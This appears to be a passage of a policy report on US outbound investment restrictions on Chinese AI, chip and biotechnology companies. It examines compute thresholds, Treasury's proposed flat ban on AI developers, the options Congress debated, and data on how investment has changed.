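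GLM-5, which the Beijing company Zhipu released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which again makes the model notifiable on compute alone. An American fund still could not buy new shares privately from Zhipu, because the company has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. The exception for listed securities would allow the fund to buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where they have traded since January 2026.

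The same calculation applies to the Singapore start-up founded by three Beijing engineers. If it trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, it used about 4.8 × 10^22 operations, and the California fund need not report the deal unless the model's purpose requires it. If it used 15 trillion tokens, the total rises to 7.2 × 10^23 and the fund must file a notice.

### What a compute threshold misses

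Training compute has advantages as a test because developers keep records of it, investors can check those records, and nobody has to guess at the company's intentions. But it is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

Efficiency gains are the most obvious reason. By the same formula, pretraining Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, took about 7.9 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than GLM-5. But GLM-5 is far more capable, particularly at long programming tasks. Pretraining compute alone would suggest that leading Chinese models had not improved for a year and a half.

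A model's design also greatly affects how much computation its training requires. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. If it used all of them, training on the same data would have required about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the threshold for the ban. The resulting model would probably have been somewhat better, but DeepSeek built a competitive model without the extra computation.

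Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, is harder to handle. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its reasoning model R1, to improve several small models built by Alibaba and Meta. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the larger model. The rule's definitions include no method for deciding whether the larger model's training counts toward the smaller one's total. If it does not, a company could acquire much of the ability of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations while using far fewer itself.

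Developers also use more computation after pretraining than they did when Treasury drafted the rule. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the results, is a form of training, so it should count. But outside estimates may be too low because the usual formula omits it and developers seldom publish the amount. The computation a finished model uses to answer a user's question is not training, so it doesn't count, although a model often gives much better answers when given more time.

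Better counting rules could close some of these gaps, but not the one created by efficiency gains, which make any fixed threshold easier to stay under each year.

### The flat ban on "super intelligence systems"

Treasury's 2026 proposal would drop both the compute thresholds and the end-use tests. According to WilmerHale, it would prohibit investment in covered foreign persons that develop any "super intelligence system", or SI system. Investors would also lose the option of making an AI deal and reporting it to Treasury. The name does not refer to how intelligent a system is, but comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*).

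Rhodium Group reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The 2024 definition already included products that run partly on AI, but this mattered less because the rule applied to most of them only if they had a sensitive purpose or required a large training run. Today, investment in a company that develops AI to control robots is notifiable, though the 2024 rule does not define that control. Under the proposal, investment in a Chinese company that develops the AI in its warehouse robots would be prohibited.

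According to Rhodium Group, Treasury's reason is that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. The history of the compute thresholds supports this. A flat ban on all AI developers would also cover start-ups raising their first money, when they have often trained nothing large. An experienced investor's advice and contacts help most at that stage, and a compute test may not cover the company until it has outgrown the need for them. Investors would also not have to reconstruct training runs from a founder's records.

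The pace of AI development is a reason to replace the compute thresholds, but not to drop the end-use tests. Whether a company intends its product for target identification remains just as useful a test as models improve. Treasury's best answer is that intentions can change after the investment, and that the Chinese government can direct a civilian company's work to military use. That answer is strong for general-purpose models, which an army can use as readily as an office can, but much weaker for a company whose only AI product sorts fruit or reads X-rays, which a flat ban also covers.

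A flat ban would also end most notices of AI investments, so the U.S. Treasury Department would know less about the companies that American investors consider promising. In the program's first 21 months, the department received about 100 notices of chip and AI investments, which officials can use to see where American money is going before deciding what to forbid.

A compromise would be to ban investment in developers of general-purpose models at any level of compute, keep the bans on military and surveillance systems, and require notice for the rest. Investors would then have to decide which models count as general-purpose, which is less precise than checking whether training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. But they could still invest in a company that makes fruit-sorting AI, as long as they gave notice.

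The flat ban's reach into Chinese industry depends heavily on how Treasury defines "develop". If Treasury keeps its 2024 definition, the ban would cover carmakers that train their own driving models, as the large Chinese manufacturers increasingly do, but not those that install another company's driving software without modifying the model.

### Wider chip rules and new sectors

Treasury's proposal would extend the chip bans to products that matter for AI data centers. Rhodium Group lists high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors, and optical components that carry data between machines. Investors would have to notify Treasury of deals involving the connections used in high-performance computing. The proposal would also prohibit investment in makers of inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, an older way of printing circuits than the extreme ultraviolet method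 named in the 2024 rule. Investment in makers of the radiation-hardened chips that satellites need would be prohibited too. The compound semiconductor ban would expand from fabricating gallium-based chips to developing a wider group that includes silicon carbide.

Investors would have to give notice of investments in companies that develop or produce any other chip, or that make equipment for testing chips, packaging them or making older generations of them. This may loosen the controls on equipment for older chips, because the 2024 rule prohibits investment in makers of volume fabrication machines whatever generation of chip the machines produce. Moving some of these makers to the notice tier would allow investments that are now prohibited.

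Congress listed supercomputing and hypersonic systems as separate sectors in the COINS Act. Investment in supercomputers was already prohibited under the chip sector. Hypersonic systems, which can travel at five times the speed of sound or more, are new, but their addition will probably affect few investors because venture funds don't usually invest in Chinese missile programs.

Biotechnology is a much larger addition, and Treasury made it on its own initiative under a power in the Act. According to WilmerHale, the proposed ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make dangerous toxins or explosives, but also those that make medicines, vaccines or biofuels this way. It would also cover brain-computer interfaces, including ones that need no surgery. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to begin by asking for notice, to learn where the risks were. It also notes that most of the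 new categories have no technical limits.

According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, Treasury's stated reasons include biological weapons, damage to American supply chains, and the danger that rival countries will learn to make militarily useful technology themselves. Biological weapons are a good reason to forbid investment in work on toxins but a poor reason to forbid it in an ordinary vaccine company, where Treasury has to rely on the supply-chain argument. That argument is about economic dependence, which an American stake in a Chinese drug maker could either reduce or deepen. European drug companies could also keep investing, and Rhodium Group reports that Treasury itself worries about putting American firms at a disadvantage.

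## What the Congressional Research Service found, and the dispute over scope

Members of Congress argued for almost a decade about which investments to restrict, and how, before they passed the COINS Act. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) provides a good short record of that argument in *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). CRS works for both parties and makes no recommendations, so the paper sets out the options and ends with questions for Congress.

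The Congressional Research Service (CRS) has rewritten the paper as the policy changed. The first version, *Proposals to Regulate U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2024), came out in April of that year, before Treasury published its draft rule. By early September the title began with "Regulation" instead of "Proposals to Regulate", and the December version described Treasury's final rule. Cathleen D. Cimino-Isaacs and Karen M. Sutter, trade and finance specialists at CRS, are listed as authors on the April and December versions. The online archive EveryCRSReport's copy of the 26 March 2026 version lists no authors.

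In 2024, CRS asked how much the government could know about American investment in China when investors did not have to report it. By March 2026, investors were filing notices, and CRS had replaced that question with one about the exceptions for passive investment, which gives the investor no say in the company. It asked whether these exceptions might let American money support Chinese technology with both civilian and military uses. Since the first version, CRS has also asked, with little change, whether the rules make the United States less attractive to investors than large economies without such rules. The March version also asked whether Treasury planned to issue new rules, and Treasury has since answered that question with its October proposal.

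### Four ways to restrict investment

Congress first considered outbound controls when it reformed CFIUS in 2018. The original bill would have covered some outbound deals, such as joint ventures in which an American technology firm gave a foreign partner its intellectual property and support. Lawmakers weakened or dropped the outbound provisions, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead. In 2021 Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn revived the idea with a bill to protect supply chains as well as national security.

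By 2023, members of Congress were considering four main approaches to controlling investment in China. Suppose an American fund wants to buy 10% of a private Shanghai company that designs AI chips.

Under a notice-only law, the fund could buy the stake but would have to report it, so officials could see where American money was going. The Senate added such a measure, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act (S. 2678), to its annual defense bill in July 2023 by 91 votes to 6, but Congress left it out of the final law.

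Under sector rules, a fund investing in a chip company would compare the company's chips with a published technical threshold, then either abandon the deal or report it. Representatives Michael McCaul and Gregory Meeks proposed such rules in H.R. 6349, which would have written much of Biden's order into law and added technologies and countries. The added technologies included hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, both of which Congress later put in the COINS Act.

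A third bill, H.R. 3136, would have required case-by-case review. The fund would take its plan to a new committee of government agencies, which could approve the deal, change its terms or block it.

Under a sanctions law such as H.R. 760, the fund could buy the stake unless the government had named the Shanghai company for its ties to the Chinese military or surveillance system. If it had, Americans could not deal with the company at all. Supporters liked that investors from other countries might also stay away because they depend on the dollar. A sector ban does not stop a Japanese fund from taking the American fund's place.

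Biden chose sector bans, with notice for less sensitive technologies. Congress kept that combination and added optional sanctions, so case-by-case review is the only one of the four designs that did not become law. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, gave the main arguments against case-by-case review to a congressional advisory commission. Her *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) explains that officials know much more about American companies, the targets in CFIUS cases, than about start-ups in China. They also have less leverage over a company that operates abroad and doesn't need their continuing approval. Fixed rules let investors plan without waiting for a decision.

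Her point about information is strong, but fixed rules leave the problem to investors, who must investigate the same Chinese start-up without help from American intelligence agencies. A review could also stop a dangerous deal just below a technical threshold or allow a harmless one just above it. Those gains would justify the staff and delays only if enough deals fell near a threshold, and nobody knew how many did when Congress was choosing.

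Sanctions lists have different weaknesses. The government must gather evidence against each company, and the company can sue. The phone maker Xiaomi sued in 2021 and was removed from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, adds in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* (2024) that officials can list a company only after noticing what it does, and that owners can evade a listing through subsidiaries and shell companies. Kilcrease also warned that using full blocking sanctions now would encourage China to build payment systems that avoid the dollar, which would weaken the threat of sanctions in a crisis.

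Kilcrease and Bauerle Danzman both saw a role for lists alongside sector rules. They wanted Congress to extend the existing ban on buying public securities of certain Chinese military companies to cover private companies too. Sector rules would then apply to start-ups that officials had never heard of, and a list would cover known offenders.

### The case that the controls are too weak

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted much broader restrictions. A month after Treasury finished the 2024 rule, Bryan Burack argued in *Congress Should Strengthen Treasury's Investment Restrictions for China* (2024) that the rule left most American investment in China untouched because it exempted public securities. Americans held hundreds of billions of dollars in Chinese shares and bonds, and had at times held more than a trillion. Burack also objected that the rule left out biotechnology,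 allowed investment in makers of older chips, and tied much of the AI coverage to military or surveillance purposes that a company could easily disguise.

On AI, some supporters of narrow rules agreed with him. Kilcrease warned in May 2024 that a ban limited to software exclusively for military or surveillance use would probably catch no deals, and recommended adding a threshold based on computing power. Treasury widened the test and added such a threshold in its final rule. It has also accepted two of Burack's main complaints, with the flat AI ban and the biotechnology rules in its 2026 proposal.

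It has not accepted his complaint about public securities, which CRS's question on passive investment also concerns. Bauerle Danzman replies that ordinary money is easy to replace. Shares listed outside the United States were worth about $62.8 trillion in 2023, so a ban on American purchases would leave Chinese companies with many other possible buyers. Also, when an American buys existing shares on an exchange, the money goes to another shareholder and not directly to the company.

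That reply is weaker when a company sells new shares. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a report from the financial data firm PitchBook, describes four Chinese AI and chip companies that raised a combined $2.4 billion in Hong Kong over eight days in January 2026. The companies can spend that money on research, and the exception lets Americans buy shares in such offerings.

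Stock markets also affect private investment, because venture funds back young companies partly in the hope of selling their shares to the public later. Bauerle Danzman herself recommended barring Americans from buying shares in a limited set of Chinese companies to make early investments less attractive. Her proposal is the best answer to CRS's question. A ban on shares in selected AI and chip companies could reduce the reward for financing their successors, while a ban on all Chinese shares would mostly change who owns them.

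Burack's proposal to ban investment in older chips is harder to judge. China already has the technology to make them, so American know-how adds less. Kilcrease thought outbound controls might help limit China's growth in this market but was unsure whether they could do so without harming American interests.

Narrow rules also leave a gap, because they cover investments although the stated worry is about know-how. Bauerle Danzman expected some investors to turn to consulting, venture loans or university research partnerships, which can pass on expertise without a purchase of shares. She proposed covering any investment in which the American investor supplied management expertise, took part in important decisions, or gained control or specified governance rights. Treasury instead covered share purchases of any size in private companies. Investors can more easily check whether that rule applies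 to them, but it covers a passive shareholder with a two percent stake while leaving out a consultant who advises the chief executive every week.

### Trump's review of the order

President Trump took office in January 2025, less than three weeks after the 2024 rule took effect. The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum of 21 February, directed officials to review whether Biden's order included "sufficient controls to address national security threats". Trump wanted them to consider restricting investment in five more sectors: biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace, advanced manufacturing and directed energy, which includes laser weapons. He also wanted them to consider covering publicly traded securities and money from pension funds and university endowments.

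The memorandum supported Burack's position on passive investment. It accused China of exploiting American investors by selling them securities and lobbying the firms that compile stock indexes to include Chinese companies. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so an American saver may own shares in a Chinese chip maker without having chosen it. The memorandum also welcomed passive investment in the United States from all foreigners. The two positions are compatible because a passive foreign shareholder in an American company gets no access to its technology. The worry about American investment in China is that the money itself pays for military development, though that worry is weak wherever China can easily replace the money.

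The review has produced no ban on ordinary stock purchases, and the October 2026 proposal would still exempt them, as Wiseman and Tang reported. The proposal does include hypersonics and biotechnology, both from Trump's list of possible sectors. The administration has therefore widened the range of forbidden technologies much more than the range of forbidden investments.

### Would other investors fill the gap?

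Business groups accepted some controls but wanted them narrow. In the December 2024 version of its paper, CRS quoted the US Chamber of Commerce's request for "clear, workable rules" that would not deter companies from lawful business. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign firms could take any market share that American companies lost in China. If an American chip company can't expand a Chinese factory, a Korean or European competitor may supply its customers instead. China would then still get the same chips, and the American company would have less money for research.

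Kilcrease agreed that controls were unlikely to work for long if the United States acted alone. South Korea and Taiwan have outbound rules, and the G7 countries endorsed the general idea in May 2023. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments in chips, AI and quantum technology, but did not ban any. The COINS Act directs US officials to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. Bauerle Danzman argued that allies are more likely to cooperate if the rules deal only with national security, so Treasury's use of supply-chain arguments for its biotechnology ban could make agreement harder.

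Other countries' venture funds are less obvious replacements for American ones than their chip companies are. According to Bauerle Danzman, Americans supplied more than half of the foreign money in Chinese venture deals, private equity and acquisitions, and an even larger share in sensitive technologies. Her figures exclude new factories and offices, so they don't measure the American share of all foreign investment in China.

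Chinese investors are the more likely substitutes. Tng and George found government-linked investors in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. That weakens the argument for cutting off money but has little bearing on know-how. Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says in KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* that Chinese AI companies will find money anyway and value American backers more for "the name recognition".

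CRS's question about competitiveness concerns the fund management business that the United States could lose even if American companies lost no customers in China. A fund manager who wants to invest freely in China now has a reason to organize the fund in Singapore and keep Americans out of its decisions. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

### Notices and penalties

The U.S. Treasury Department received roughly 100 notices in the program's first 21 months from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. It also published more than 50 answers to common questions and looked for deals that investors had failed to report or should not have made.

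The number of notices is a poor measure of the program's effect. A fund files no notice if it gives up on a prohibited deal or decides that investing in Chinese AI is no longer worth the legal cost. A low count could mean that the rules deter investors, that few Americans wanted such deals anyway, or that some investors aren't reporting their deals.

In July 2026 Treasury fined an American company $200,000 over its subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to AiSeek's *U.S. Treasury proposes expanding high-tech investment restrictions on China* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reports. The fine was more than twice the investment and about half of the $377,700 maximum set in 2025. The $50,000 minimum in the 2026 proposal would not have exempted the deal.

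Treasury's October 2026 account of the program's record mentions no forced sale of an investment. It doesn't mention the July fine either, so the omission is only weak evidence that no sale was forced. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the coming changes would presumably be "more enforcement-minded".

### Did the order reduce American investment?

In a 2023 study, CSET counted 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021, about 17 percent of all investments in Chinese AI companies. KrASIA and others reported that Americans had put more than $40 billion into 251 companies. That overstates the American contribution, because the $40 billion is the total value of those deals, including money from Chinese and other investors.

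The deals averaged 57 a year, which happens to match the rate of notices since January 2025. But the notices also cover chips, and they exclude prohibited deals and many small AI investments. Several investors in one deal may each file a notice. The rates can therefore match even if American investment has changed a great deal.

Much of the fall came before the order. Park, writing for the South Korean newspaper *Asia Economy*, reported that American venture investment in China dropped in 2019 to about a quarter of its 2018 peak of $17.4 billion, amid the trade war and waning interest in Chinese technology. It later recovered, then fell again. By Bauerle Danzman's figures, which include acquisitions and private equity, American investment in 2023 was 30 percent of its 2021 value. She attributed the decline to American policy and to the Chinese government's crackdown on its own technology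 companies. The value of new plants and offices in China announced by foreign companies from all countries also fell, from about $120 billion in 2018 to less than $20 billion in 2022. Biden's order could not have caused that drop, because it did not yet exist and has never applied to most of those companies.

Investors' anticipation of the order may have added to the fall. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) reports that venture rounds with American backers fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023. Technology, media and telecommunications made up 40 percent of the first figure and 17 percent of the second, so investment in those industries fell by about 80 percent, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. A single $2 billion round for the fashion retailer Shein accounts for most of that gap, so the gap may not reflect the coming restrictions.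 Without that round, investment outside technology would have fallen by 74 percent. Biden also did not sign the order until August 2023, and the sharp tightening of US chip export controls in October 2022 may have contributed to the fall.

PitchBook's figures for the years since then cover all foreign investors, not only Americans:

| Period | Chinese AI venture deals | Share of value in deals with foreign investors | Value of those deals |
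|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | about $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | about $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | about $2.0 billion |

Foreign participation thus rose after the rule took effect. This doesn't show that the rule failed, because investors from the Gulf or elsewhere in Asia could account for the increase, and one or two large deals can change the result. The smart-glasses maker Rokid alone raised $2 billion in January 2026. These percentages also aren't directly comparable with CSET's, because the two databases clearly count different things. CSET's figures imply that deals with American participants made up 37 percent of the money raised by Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, while PitchBook puts the peak share for all foreigners at about 10 percent.

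The fall in American support for Chinese funds is clearer. Tan, Tng and George's *2026 APAC Private Capital Outlook* (2026) found that American institutions' commitments to funds focused on Greater China were still well below historical levels in June 2026, despite a small rise from 2025. The rule permits many of these commitments if the fund promises to keep the American money out of restricted deals. Some institutions may be avoiding more than the law requires, as Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) suggests when it describes the rules' "cascading effect" through the investment chain. But poor returns and the risk of further restrictions are also good reasons to stay away.

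Since spring 2026, China's own restrictions have made the order's effect harder to isolate. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. In April it was also planning to require leading AI companies to get official approval before accepting American investment, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. If an American fund now stays out of a Chinese AI company, either government may be the reason. The plan also suggests that Chinese officials see risks in the expertise and contacts that American investors bring, which Biden's order treats as a benefit to China.

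Kilcrease urged Congress to require independent evaluation from the start, because the government has rarely checked whether its economic security programs work. The COINS Act requires annual reports on enforcement and other matters, with the first due by June 2027. To find out whether the controls slowed Chinese technology, researchers would need to do more than count penalties and compare companies that lost American backers with similar companies that never had them.
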